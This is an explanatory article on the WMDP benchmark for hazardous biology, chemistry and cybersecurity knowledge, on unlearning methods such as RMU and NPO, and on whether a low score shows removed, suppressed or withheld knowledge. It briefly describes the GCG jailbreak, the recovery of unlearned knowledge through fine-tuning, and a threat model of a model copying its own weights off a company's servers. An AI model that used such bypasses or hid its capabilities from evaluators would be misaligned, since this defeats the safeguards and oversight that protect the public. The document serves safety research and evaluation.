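# What a Low Score on a Hazardous-Knowledge Benchmark Shows: WMDP, Unlearning and Refusal

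## The WMDP benchmark and what its authors said a low score means

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is meant to estimate how much a language model knows that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Li, Pan and colleagues released the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with a method for lowering a model's score on them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and the data company Scale AI convened the academics and consultants who did the work, at a cost of more than $200,000.

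A high score on such a test is fairly easy to interpret, since no model gets 80% of hard four-choice questions right by luck. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may never have learned the material, or it may have learned it and later been trained in a way that stops it from giving the right answers. That training may or may not have removed the knowledge.

### Language models and their safeguards

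A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Any information the model learns about virology or computer code is stored in these weights, usually spread across many of them, with no separate entry for "virology" that a developer could find and delete like a file.

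Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights again. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous requests paired with replies that decline them, until the model routinely declines such requests. This training can be bypassed with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, and users and researchers keep finding new ones.

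Much also depends on who holds the weights. A company can keep them on its own servers and offer access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model and receive text back, and sometimes fine-tune it under the company's supervision. If the company instead publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model, inspect its internal workings and fine-tune it for any purpose, and the company cannot recall it.

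Developers test for hazardous knowledge because a model that answers expert questions might save an attacker years of study. Li and colleagues mentioned coding assistants that let novices carry out cyberattacks, and biology assistants that troubleshoot the steps where a weapons project would otherwise stall. A 2023 White House executive order called for investigation of such risks, and the large AI companies were building their own tests. Most of these tests were private and manual, and each covered one narrow path to harm, such as a model hacking well enough to copy its own weights off the company's servers. Li and colleagues objected that outside researchers could learn little from private tests, and that a model's poor performance on a few specific paths does not guarantee safety on all the others. The same is true of a low score on any test, including WMDP.

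### Building the questions

The work began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker must take and where a language model could help. The biology model starts with planning an attack, continues through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. The cybersecurity model has four stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (finding a flaw in the target and writing code to exploit it), exploitation, and what the intruder does after getting in. The chemistry model runs from procuring materials through synthesis and purification to transport and deployment. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions that an adversary might face during these steps, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

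The coverage is uneven, partly by design. The biology questions lean towards agents that spread from person to person, where Li and colleagues saw most of the emerging risk. The cybersecurity questions lean heavily towards weaponization, often the hardest part of an attack, and only 20 of the 1,987 cover reconnaissance. Throughout, Li and colleagues preferred offensive to defensive knowledge, because they expected other researchers to use the benchmark to remove knowledge from models, and removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols would benefit no one.

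The questions in a public test of weapons knowledge could instruct an attacker, so the consortium sorted knowledge into levels of hazard. These range from textbook material that a model should keep, such as the role of mitochondria in the cell, to actual instructions for a weapon. WMDP tests the expert knowledge in between, which is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of such instructions. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, for example, is a precursor to the development of new viruses. In chemistry, a single topic such as synthesis includes both harmless and very sensitive questions, so the writers looked for neighbours, which are questions close to the limit of what they could publish. A cyberweapon has components (a payload, a trigger, a means of infection), and a question can cover one of them without describing the whole weapon.

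Experts then flagged questions they considered too sensitive based on their own view of the risks, and the consortium immediately dropped them. Two more experts reviewed every question in biology and chemistry, the areas of most concern. Lawyers checked the set against United States export controls. Because of this filtering, WMDP leaves out the knowledge that matters most and tests closely related knowledge instead, which is why its name includes the word "proxy".

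### Two versions

WMDP has been published in two versions with different numbers of questions. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, reports 4,157 questions and presents a method called CUT for lowering the score. The final version of the paper has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It also replaces CUT with a simpler successor, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Later studies use the smaller set, and the figures below refer to it. A few plots in the final paper still show results from the first release, including a test of whether fine-tuning raises the cybersecurity score again, so numbers from those plots are not strictly comparable with the rest.

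### A measure and a target

WMDP has had two uses from the start. One is to measure a model's hazardous knowledge. For instance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by the developers of a model called CWM, compares it with three other openly available models. CWM scored 78.1% on the biology questions, and the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. The report concludes that CWM had no more knowledge in this area than models people could already download. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included in 2024 as an upper bound, scored 82.2%.

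WMDP's other use is as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Li and colleagues defined the task as lowering accuracy on WMDP while keeping performance on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They attempted unlearning only for biology and cybersecurity. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measurement, but were unsure whether removing the knowledge they test was worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

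Researchers still use WMDP in this second way. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 that has become the usual test subject in this field. Its biology score fell from 64.6% to between 25.5% and 27.4%, depending on the method, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

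### How low is low?

Li and colleagues used forced-choice scoring. The software shows the model a question, four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". It then records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. The model cannot leave a question blank, and a refusal that it would have written in conversation is not recorded. Other evaluators let the model write its answer, so refusals can occur. The developers of CWM found that gpt-oss-120b, one of their comparison models, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

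Random guessing on four options gives 25% on average, which is the chance level. Individual guessers' scores vary around that average with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), where n is the number of questions. For the 1,273 biology questions this is 1.2 percentage points, so 95% of guessers would score within about 2.4 points of 25%. Scores vary more on smaller sets, such as the 122 biology questions in the last row of the table, which the consortium held back as too sensitive to publish.

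| Question set | Questions | Range that holds 95% of guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 22.6% to 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 23.1% to 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Private biology questions | 122 | 17.3% to 32.7% |

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured Zephyr-7B on the biology questions with forced-choice scoring. The original model got 64.4%, and the version that Li's team had put through RMU got 29.9%. The second score is low, but it is about four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, and a guesser would do that well only once in tens of thousands of attempts. Something that helps with the questions therefore still affects the model's answers.

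The comparison is plainer if the scores are rescaled with the formula (score − 25) / 75, so that chance is zero and a perfect result is 100%. The original model's 64.4% then becomes about 53%, and the unlearned model's 29.9% becomes about 7%. RMU removed roughly seven eighths of the model's advantage over guessing. The original model performs as if it knew the answers to about 669 of the 1,273 questions and guessed at the rest, and the unlearned model performs as if it knew about 83.

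The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but knowledge can be partial. A model that could always rule out two wrong options and then guessed would score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the questions. An average score also doesn't show which topics the remaining knowledge covers. Two models with rather different implications for safety could both score 29.9% in biology. One might retain a little knowledge of every topic. The other might have lost everything else but still be able to answer more than half of the 135 questions in the "expanding access" category, which deals with obtaining and releasing pathogens.

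Rescaling also explains why most of the research concentrates on biology. Li and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B's original score on the cybersecurity questions at only 44.0%, or 25% after rescaling, so unlearning had much less to remove than in biology. Łucki and colleagues reported mainly biology results because the cybersecurity gap between original and unlearned models was so small that their results there were volatile.

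### The inference from a low score

Li and colleagues wrote that because WMDP measures knowledge of hazardous topics, models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They meant a high score only as a warning. Models with a high score are "not necessarily unsafe", they wrote, since they may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

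The reassurance rests on an argument that can be set out as follows.

1. The score reflects what the model knows.
2. The questions stand in for the dangerous knowledge that the benchmark leaves out.
3. A model needs that knowledge in order to be of much help with misuse.
4. Therefore a model with a low score would be of little help with misuse.

Li and colleagues discussed the common objection that the real obstacle to a biological weapon is getting the equipment and reagents. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge help an attacker get around it, and that knowledge of worse agents increases the potential harm in any case. The objection bears mostly on high scores, because if equipment is what stops people, a model that has the knowledge is less dangerous than it looks, but one that lacks it is no more dangerous.

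Inferring from a low score that a model would give little help is safest when the model works from memory alone. According to the paper, a low-skilled person can find much of the material on building a biological agent through routine online searches. A model with a search tool could presumably find it too, and explain it. Knowledge is also hard to separate from skill in cybersecurity, where 598 of the 1,987 questions ask the model to review a function or dissect a packet of network data, which is closer to reading comprehension than to recall.

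Li and colleagues directly tested whether the questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge. They gave the 122 private questions in the table above to Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, and they concluded that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

This is useful evidence, because unlearning might have affected only the published topics and left the sensitive ones alone. But the experiment covered only one small model and one method, and with 122 questions a score as high as 32% would be indistinguishable from guessing. The private questions were also produced by the same process as the public ones, with the same format and scoring. If RMU had only disrupted the model's ability to pick a letter whenever a question touched on virology, both scores would have fallen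 in the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite the same experiment to show that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The experiment does not show this, because it tested the models only on answering multiple-choice questions.

The remaining premise, that the score reflects what the model knows, is quite plausible for a model that nobody has tampered with. A model can pick up some points from the wording of the options alone, but that makes its score too high rather than too low. If an ordinary model gets 30% on the biology questions, the most likely explanation is that it is small or that its training data included little virology, and either would also leave it unable to explain virology to an attacker.

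The premise that a low score reflects missing knowledge is least secure when someone optimizes for the score, because any change to the weights that spoils the answers will lower it, whether or not the knowledge is lost. Li and colleagues took some care to address this by keeping the WMDP questions out of the unlearning process. For biology, they trained on the scientific papers from which the questions came, so the effect would have to generalize from the papers to the questions. But they still measured success by the score, and their comparisons between methods depended on it.

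Their statements about what the low score meant vary in strength. The Center for AI Safety told the public that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse, whereas unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". The paper's claims are more guarded and concern models behind an API, where the company can apply unlearning as the last step before customers get access. Li and colleagues concede that if the weights are downloadable, a malicious actor could easily put the information back. In their section on robustness, they also observe that RMU alters only three layers of the network, so that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

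## How unlearning lowers the score

RMU alters three layers early in the network. Li and colleagues trained these layers to garble the model's representation of hazardous text before it reaches the later layers, which turn it into an answer. The training never rewarded wrong answers, so the lower score is an indirect effect of the garbling.

### Activations

Zephyr-7B turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. Its 32 layers then adjust that vector one after another, based on the preceding tokens. The vector a layer outputs is its activation for that token (many papers call it a hidden state or representation). The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay the same. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token.

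An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a direction and a length. Later layers depend on both. Training adjusts them to arrows within a certain range of lengths, where differences in direction correspond to differences in meaning. If an early layer produces an activation far outside that range, the later layers still produce an output, but it may have little to do with the text.

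### The two losses

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. For RMU, Li and colleagues computed the loss from the activations at one chosen layer instead of from the model's output. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and drew a random vector u of length 1, which stayed fixed throughout training.

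Write h(t) for the activation of token t at the chosen layer in the model under training, and h₀(t) for the same activation in the original model. The loss then has two parts:

L(forget) = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous texts

L(retain) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary texts

The double bars with the square denote squared distance: subtract one vector from the other, square each difference and add up the results. The number c sets the length of the target. The forget loss reaches zero only when every token of every hazardous text has the same activation, c·u, so that nothing at this layer distinguishes one pathogen from another. The retain loss reaches zero when ordinary text produces exactly the activations it did before. Training minimizes the weighted sum

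L = L(forget) + α·L(retain)

where a larger α gives more protection to ordinary text.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues measured the loss at layer 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They updated weights only in that layer and the two before it, so the other 29 layers are identical to the original model's. They did this partly to reduce computation, since training can skip every layer above layer 7, which makes the method practical for much larger models.

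Each training step computes one loss on a hazardous passage and another on an ordinary one, then updates the three layers. To unlearn two subjects, the software alternates between biology and cybersecurity passages. The hazardous cybersecurity text came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical content, and only passages rated 9 or higher went into the forget set. The ordinary text came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled retain sets of general biology papers and harmless code, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text had little in common with the hazardous text, because training on closely related text tended to restore the knowledge it was meant to remove.

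### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096. Let u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 10, so the target is (8, 6). In the original model, a token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 2), and a token in an article on football has (2, −1). The forget loss starts at (1 − 8)² + (2 − 6)² = 65. The retain loss starts at zero because the model hasn't changed yet.

The table compares this starting point with two possible updates, using α = 1,200.

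| | Virology token | Football token | Forget loss | Retain loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Crude update | (6, 5) | (2.1, −1.2) | 5 | 0.05 | 65 |
| Selective update | (6, 5) | (2.02, −1.01) | 5 | 0.0005 | 5.6 |

Both updates move the virology token most of the way to the target and make its arrow more than three times as long. The crude update also moves the football token by about a fifth of a unit, and because α is so large, this cancels the entire gain. Training therefore favours the selective update, in which the three layers learn to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text and treat them differently. The total does not depend on whether the model still holds any fact about virology.

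### From a chosen direction to a random one

CUT, the method in the first release, was meant to make the model process hazardous text as a novice would. Li and colleagues took the model's activations when a prompt cast it as a novice in a hazardous subject and subtracted its activations when the prompt cast it as an expert. CUT then pushed the activations on hazardous text along this "novice minus expert" direction. The published method, RMU, uses a random direction instead, because Li and colleagues had concluded that CUT worked mainly by increasing the activations' magnitude, which makes them harder for later layers to process.

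The random draw alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. The entries of u lie between 0 and 1, so none is negative, and two such vectors in 4,096 dimensions are only about 41 degrees apart. If the entries could equally be negative, the vectors would be almost at right angles. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a better test, in which RMU's target was a vector associated with truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned, and their scores rose on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The direction can evidently affect other behaviour, but unlearning does not depend on choosing a particular one.

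The target's length matters more, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) analyses a drawback of setting it with a fixed c. The usual length of an activation varies with the layer and the text, so a c that is large enough to be disruptive at one layer may be normal at another. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant called Adaptive RMU, which instead sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of each activation's length in the original model.

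### The 2024 results

The scores below are from Li and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage before and after unlearning. The scores before unlearning differ slightly between the CUT and RMU rows because the CUT rows use the first release of the questions and the RMU rows use the final set.

| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
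| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, two larger open-weight models, started with much higher biology scores than Zephyr-7B but ended within three points of it after unlearning. This pattern fits a method that blocks the processing of hazardous text, but it would also fit thorough removal of the knowledge.

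Earlier methods did far worse than RMU. Li and colleagues tried three of them on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB lowered the biology score most, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. It ruined the model's conversational ability as well. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies in multi-turn conversations, fell from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU. The comparison is a little unfair to SCRUB, which was designed for image classifiers and, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, performs poorly without most of the data to be forgotten. Still, RMU was the first method to bring WMDP scores close to chance while leaving the model usable.

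### What else the model lost

CUT barely changed Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's college biology questions, which went from 65.3% to 64.6%. RMU, however, lowered the score on introductory virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, and the score on computer security from 65% to 45%. Students and defenders need this material, and the consortium had not meant to remove it.

Such losses barely change the MMLU average. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a drop of 26.5 points in one would lower the average by less than half a point. A model can therefore lose its knowledge of an entire neighbouring subject and still appear to have kept its general knowledge.

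The choice of ordinary text explains much of the damage. Wikitext contains little virology, so the retain loss does almost nothing to train the three layers to distinguish a textbook account of how viruses replicate from a paper on making them more dangerous. Li and colleagues recognized this and published their unused retain sets, hoping later methods could use them.

The same thing happened with harmless subjects. When Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget the international and professional law questions in MMLU, accuracy on them fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they made the model forget economics, accuracy on econometrics, which it was supposed to keep, fell by only about four points. A model seems to lose more of a neighbouring subject the more closely that subject resembles the target.

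### The evidence that the knowledge was gone

A model might compute the right answer internally but output a different one. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts which of the four letters is correct from the activation at one layer. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

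The probes count against the idea that the model finds the answer and then conceals it, since a probe on a middle layer should have detected the answer. They are weaker evidence about whether the weights still hold the facts. A probe reads the activations the model computes while processing a question, and by layer 7 RMU has already garbled the model's representation of that question. If the model could no longer look up facts stored in the 25 layers above, those facts would leave no trace in the activations. A linear probe also detects only information that is encoded fairly simply.

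The other test was an attack using Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated jailbreak that appends a string of nonsense to a request and keeps swapping its tokens to find one that makes the model begin its reply with a compliant phrase. Li and colleagues chose one biology request and one cybersecurity request that the original Yi-34B refused. GCG overcame both refusals within 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end processor.

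Li and colleagues tested only two requests and one attack, and they presented the experiment as qualitative. It does show that an attack built to defeat refusals may fail against RMU. But the gibberish is harder to interpret than they allowed. A model never trained on virology would presumably answer in fluent sentences that contained mistakes, so incoherent output is as much a sign of disrupted processing as of missing knowledge.

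A fine-tuning test in the WMDP paper gave evidence that CUT had not removed the knowledge. The researchers applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the result on cybersecurity text until the loss levelled off. The cybersecurity score recovered, and the paper states that CUT does not reduce the risks from open-weight models. The appendix is inconsistent about which text was used, since its main passage names the retain set of harmless code and the plot's caption names the forget set. If the model recovered after training on harmless code, it must have kept much of what it knew, but the forget set could have taught it the material again.

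Li and colleagues treated fine-tuning after unlearning as outside the scope of their work, since a company that offers its model through an API can always apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes it. The company then has to repeat unlearning for each fine-tuned model, and the protection lasts only as long as the company controls the weights.

### Gradient difference and NPO

Two other methods appear in almost every comparison with RMU, and both act on the model's output. Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text in the forget set. It minimizes the average of log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a hazardous text.

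Log p has no lower limit. Each thousandfold drop in probability reduces the loss by another 6.9, even if the model was already unlikely to produce the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, described the result as "catastrophic collapse": forgetting improves briefly, then the model's general usefulness drops to zero and it writes gibberish. They attributed the collapse to updates that stay roughly the same size even for text the model has already unlearned.

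Gradient difference (often written GradDiff) adds a second term that applies ordinary training to a retain set:

L = average of log p(hazardous text) − λ · average of log p(ordinary text)

The number λ balances the two. The retain term slows the damage, but the first term is as unbounded as before.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the first term itself. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and keeps only the worse half of each pair. With p₀ for the probability under the original model, the loss is

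L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss approaches zero as p does, so there is little left to gain by lowering p further. Each NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. At the start, p = p₀ and the factor is 1. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the probability is a hundredth of its original value, and that text then has almost no effect on training. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

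Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent and its variants worked poorly when the model had to forget a tenth of them, but NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results even when it had to forget half.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes NPO, which acts in "output space", from RMU, which acts on hidden representations. Gradient difference and NPO make particular sentences improbable, and Yang and colleagues object that this equates losing those sentences with losing the knowledge behind them. The probability taken from one wording can shift to any other text, including nonsense. RMU is less tied to wording, but it relies on three layers to distinguish hazardous text from other text.

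Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success than WMDP allows. Ideally, they want the unlearned model to behave as if it had been trained from scratch without the forget set. When the forget set is about invented authors, researchers can train such a model and compare the unlearned one with it. Li and colleagues had no such model for WMDP, so they aimed for chance accuracy, 25%, instead. A model trained without the hazardous papers might well score higher than that by reasoning from general biology or eliminating implausible options. If so, lowering the score to 25% would remove more than the model had learned from those papers.

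### WMDP as a leaderboard in 2026

Researchers still rank unlearning methods by the two numbers that Li and colleagues reported, looking for low WMDP accuracy and high MMLU accuracy. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) calls these the "standard WMDP metrics" and adds others. In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that the ideal unlearned model scores about 25% on WMDP and keeps its MMLU score.

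Judging an unlearning method requires its MMLU score as well as its WMDP score. *RA²* (2026) compares eleven methods on Zephyr-7B, and the model with the lowest WMDP score, 24.5%, also scored only 24.7% on MMLU. A ranking by WMDP alone would have put this model first, even though it had lost nearly all its knowledge.

Even with both numbers, the rankings are less stable than they appear in the tables. The next table compares results for the same methods on the same model. The WMDP figure combines the biology and cybersecurity scores, and for Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues it is the plain mean of the two.

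| Method | Comparison | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Li and colleagues | 29.7 | 57.1 |
| RMU | *RA²* | 27.0 | 56.4 |
| RMU | Yang and colleagues | 27.2 | 49.4 |
| Gradient difference | *RA²* | 28.5 | 51.2 |
| Gradient difference | Yang and colleagues | 27.0 | 44.4 |
| NPO | *RA²* | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| NPO | Yang and colleagues | 28.6 | 50.1 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by one point when its inventors tested it and by nine in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. NPO barely changed the WMDP score in *RA²* but brought it close to chance elsewhere. The two NPO versions use different retain terms, and the term in *RA²* penalizes any change in the model's predictions on ordinary text, which may explain why that version unlearned so little. Readers who each saw only one of these tables could reach quite different conclusions about which method works.

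Tuning accounts for part of the variation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that small adjustments to a method's settings change its results substantially, and that settings suited to one model or dataset often fail on another. In their experiments on TOFU, the training loss fell steadily while the unlearned model first improved and then got worse. They therefore couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop training, and finding a good model took repeated runs, each judged by its test scores.

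Unlearning also still damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On the test *RA²* uses to measure this damage, RMU scored 29.4%, while the two methods that left WMDP accuracy above 52% scored about 55%. The new method that *RA²* proposes scored 41.8%, recovering roughly half of the loss, with WMDP accuracy at 29.4%. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that low WMDP accuracy is not sufficient evidence that a model has forgotten selectively.

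Relying on test scores weakens the safeguard of keeping the WMDP questions out of the training data. Li and colleagues also searched over settings, including the layer, the number of updates and the weight α, and compared the resulting models by their WMDP and MMLU accuracy. When researchers choose among many runs this way, the questions influence which model they report, even though no model trained on them.

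## Removed, suppressed or withheld: three meanings of a low score

Choosing the training run with the lowest WMDP score selects a model that answers badly, and a model can do that in many ways. The 1,273 biology questions have 4^1,273 possible answer sheets, a number with 767 digits. Only one of these sheets has no mistakes, and nearly all the others score close to chance.

A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. A model that gets 80% right may have seen the answers during training or picked up clues from the wording, but if evaluators can exclude both, the score shows ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, because a system that completes a task can do at least that much. They saw no way for tests to establish an upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception*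 (2026) treats this limit as a "commonplace" and gives the usual reason, that a model may have an ability the evaluator's prompts or fine-tuning failed to bring out.

Scores far below chance are an exception. A model that got 5% of the biology questions right would be about 16 standard errors below the score expected from guessing, and it could hardly avoid the right answers so consistently unless something in its weights identified them.

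When training rewards only low scores, any method of lowering the score satisfies it. Disabling one step between the fact and the answer can lower the score as much as erasing the fact, and may require a smaller change to the model.

### Three states of a model that once knew the answer

If a model learned the material and now scores near chance, its knowledge may have been removed, suppressed or withheld. Removed knowledge is no longer in the weights. Suppressed knowledge is still there, but the model fails to use it in the tested setting. The model can use withheld knowledge but declines to answer or answers wrongly, as it might after refusal training.

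The difference between suppression and withholding depends on what counts as having a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A model that withholds answers has the competence but doesn't show it. A model whose knowledge is suppressed because its early layers garble every virology question would fail even if it "tried", although repairing those layers might restore the answers.

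Researchers use these words differently. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "suppression" for anything that keeps content out of a model's outputs, including filters outside the model, so their term also covers withholding. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, has three levels. At the first, the model stops producing the content; at the second, its internal representations of the content weaken; at the third, neither its outputs nor its representations contain it. A model can also be in several states at once. It might have lost its knowledge of one topic but retain knowledge of another that it doesn't output, and both would lower its average score.

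### Three standards for removal

The literature contains at least three tests of whether knowledge is "no longer in the weights". The oldest, which Zhang and colleagues used for NPO, checks whether the model matches one trained from scratch without the forget set. An exact match means the two models have the same probability distribution. The test compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights.

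Few methods could meet that for a large model, so a relaxed version asks only that the two distributions be close. One definition of "close" comes from research on privacy. For any property a model might have,

Pr(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model has it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a property that 10% of retrained models have can occur in at most about 11% of unlearned ones.

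Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard. They argue that WMDP does not test it, because it defines its target by questions and does not specify which training documents to forget. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU as "obfuscation" of internal representations. They accept that retraining a large model is often infeasible, but argue that researchers should then name the substitute they compare against or make a weaker claim.

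Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining, even when a developer can afford it, guarantees the absence of particular documents but not of the information in them. The same information may appear elsewhere in the data, or the model may generalize to it from related material. This is why they put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining, in quotation marks.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a standard for judging this. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct year) or 1949. They imagine many parallel worlds, half with each founding year. In each world, a developer trains a model on that world's documents and then tries to remove the date with an unlearning method. An examiner with unlimited computing power receives the weights from one world and has to guess the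 year. The information counts as removed if no examiner can do better than chance.

In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process, and removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two years are equally likely to be the answer, there is one bit of uncertainty. If an examiner could use the weights to pick the right year 90% of the time, the weights would still carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

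Deeb and Roger limit the criterion to questions that are practically impossible to guess, since anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. That excludes some WMDP questions, which a model can partly reason out. The criterion also rules out an easy way to get a low score, which is to train a model to say 1949 when the truth is 1948, and the reverse. The model would score zero, but the examiner could recover every answer by swapping the two dates. The discussion below *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's essay about the paper, includes the example of a model in which every fact about Harry Potter has become its opposite. An attacker would probably notice the pattern and reverse it.

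The third standard concerns security and requires that no feasible method can recover the answer from the model without supplying it. Feasibility depends on the attacker's computing power, skill and access to the model. In practice, researchers can only try particular attacks, such as fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts to see whether it can then answer questions about the others.

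Zero information guarantees security, because no method can extract what isn't there. Security doesn't guarantee zero information, because encryption can put information out of reach without destroying it. The three standards disagree on several cases:

| Case | Same as a retrained model | No information in the weights | No feasible recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights replaced with random numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
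| Right and wrong answers swapped | No | No | No |
| Scrambled answer and its key both in the weights | No | No | Only if nobody can find and combine them |
| Scrambled answer in the weights, key destroyed | In behaviour only | Yes | Yes |
| Fact follows from other facts the model keeps | Possibly | No | No |

The first row is the reason for reporting MMLU scores as well.

### Scrambled answers

The third and fourth rows come from elementary cryptography. The answer is a bit Y, which is 0 for 1948 and 1 for 1949. A coin toss sets a key K, also 0 or 1. The stored bit C equals Y if K is 0 and the opposite of Y if K is 1. Since K is random, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the answer is, so C alone carries no information about Y. Neither does K alone, but together they determine Y.

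Suppose the weights hold a bit C in one layer and a key bit K in another, with a fresh key for each question, and the correct answer is 1 only when C and K differ. A linear probe would fail even if it had access to both. It computes aC + bK + d and predicts 1 if the result is positive. To be right when C and K are equal, it needs d ≤ 0 and a + b + d ≤ 0, so a + b + 2d ≤ 0. To be right when they differ, it needs a + d > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + 2d > 0. No choice of a, b and d satisfies both, although the weights hold all the information and a slightly more complex classifier would recover the answer.

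If the developer erases every copy of K, the answer is gone, and no amount of computing will bring it back from C.

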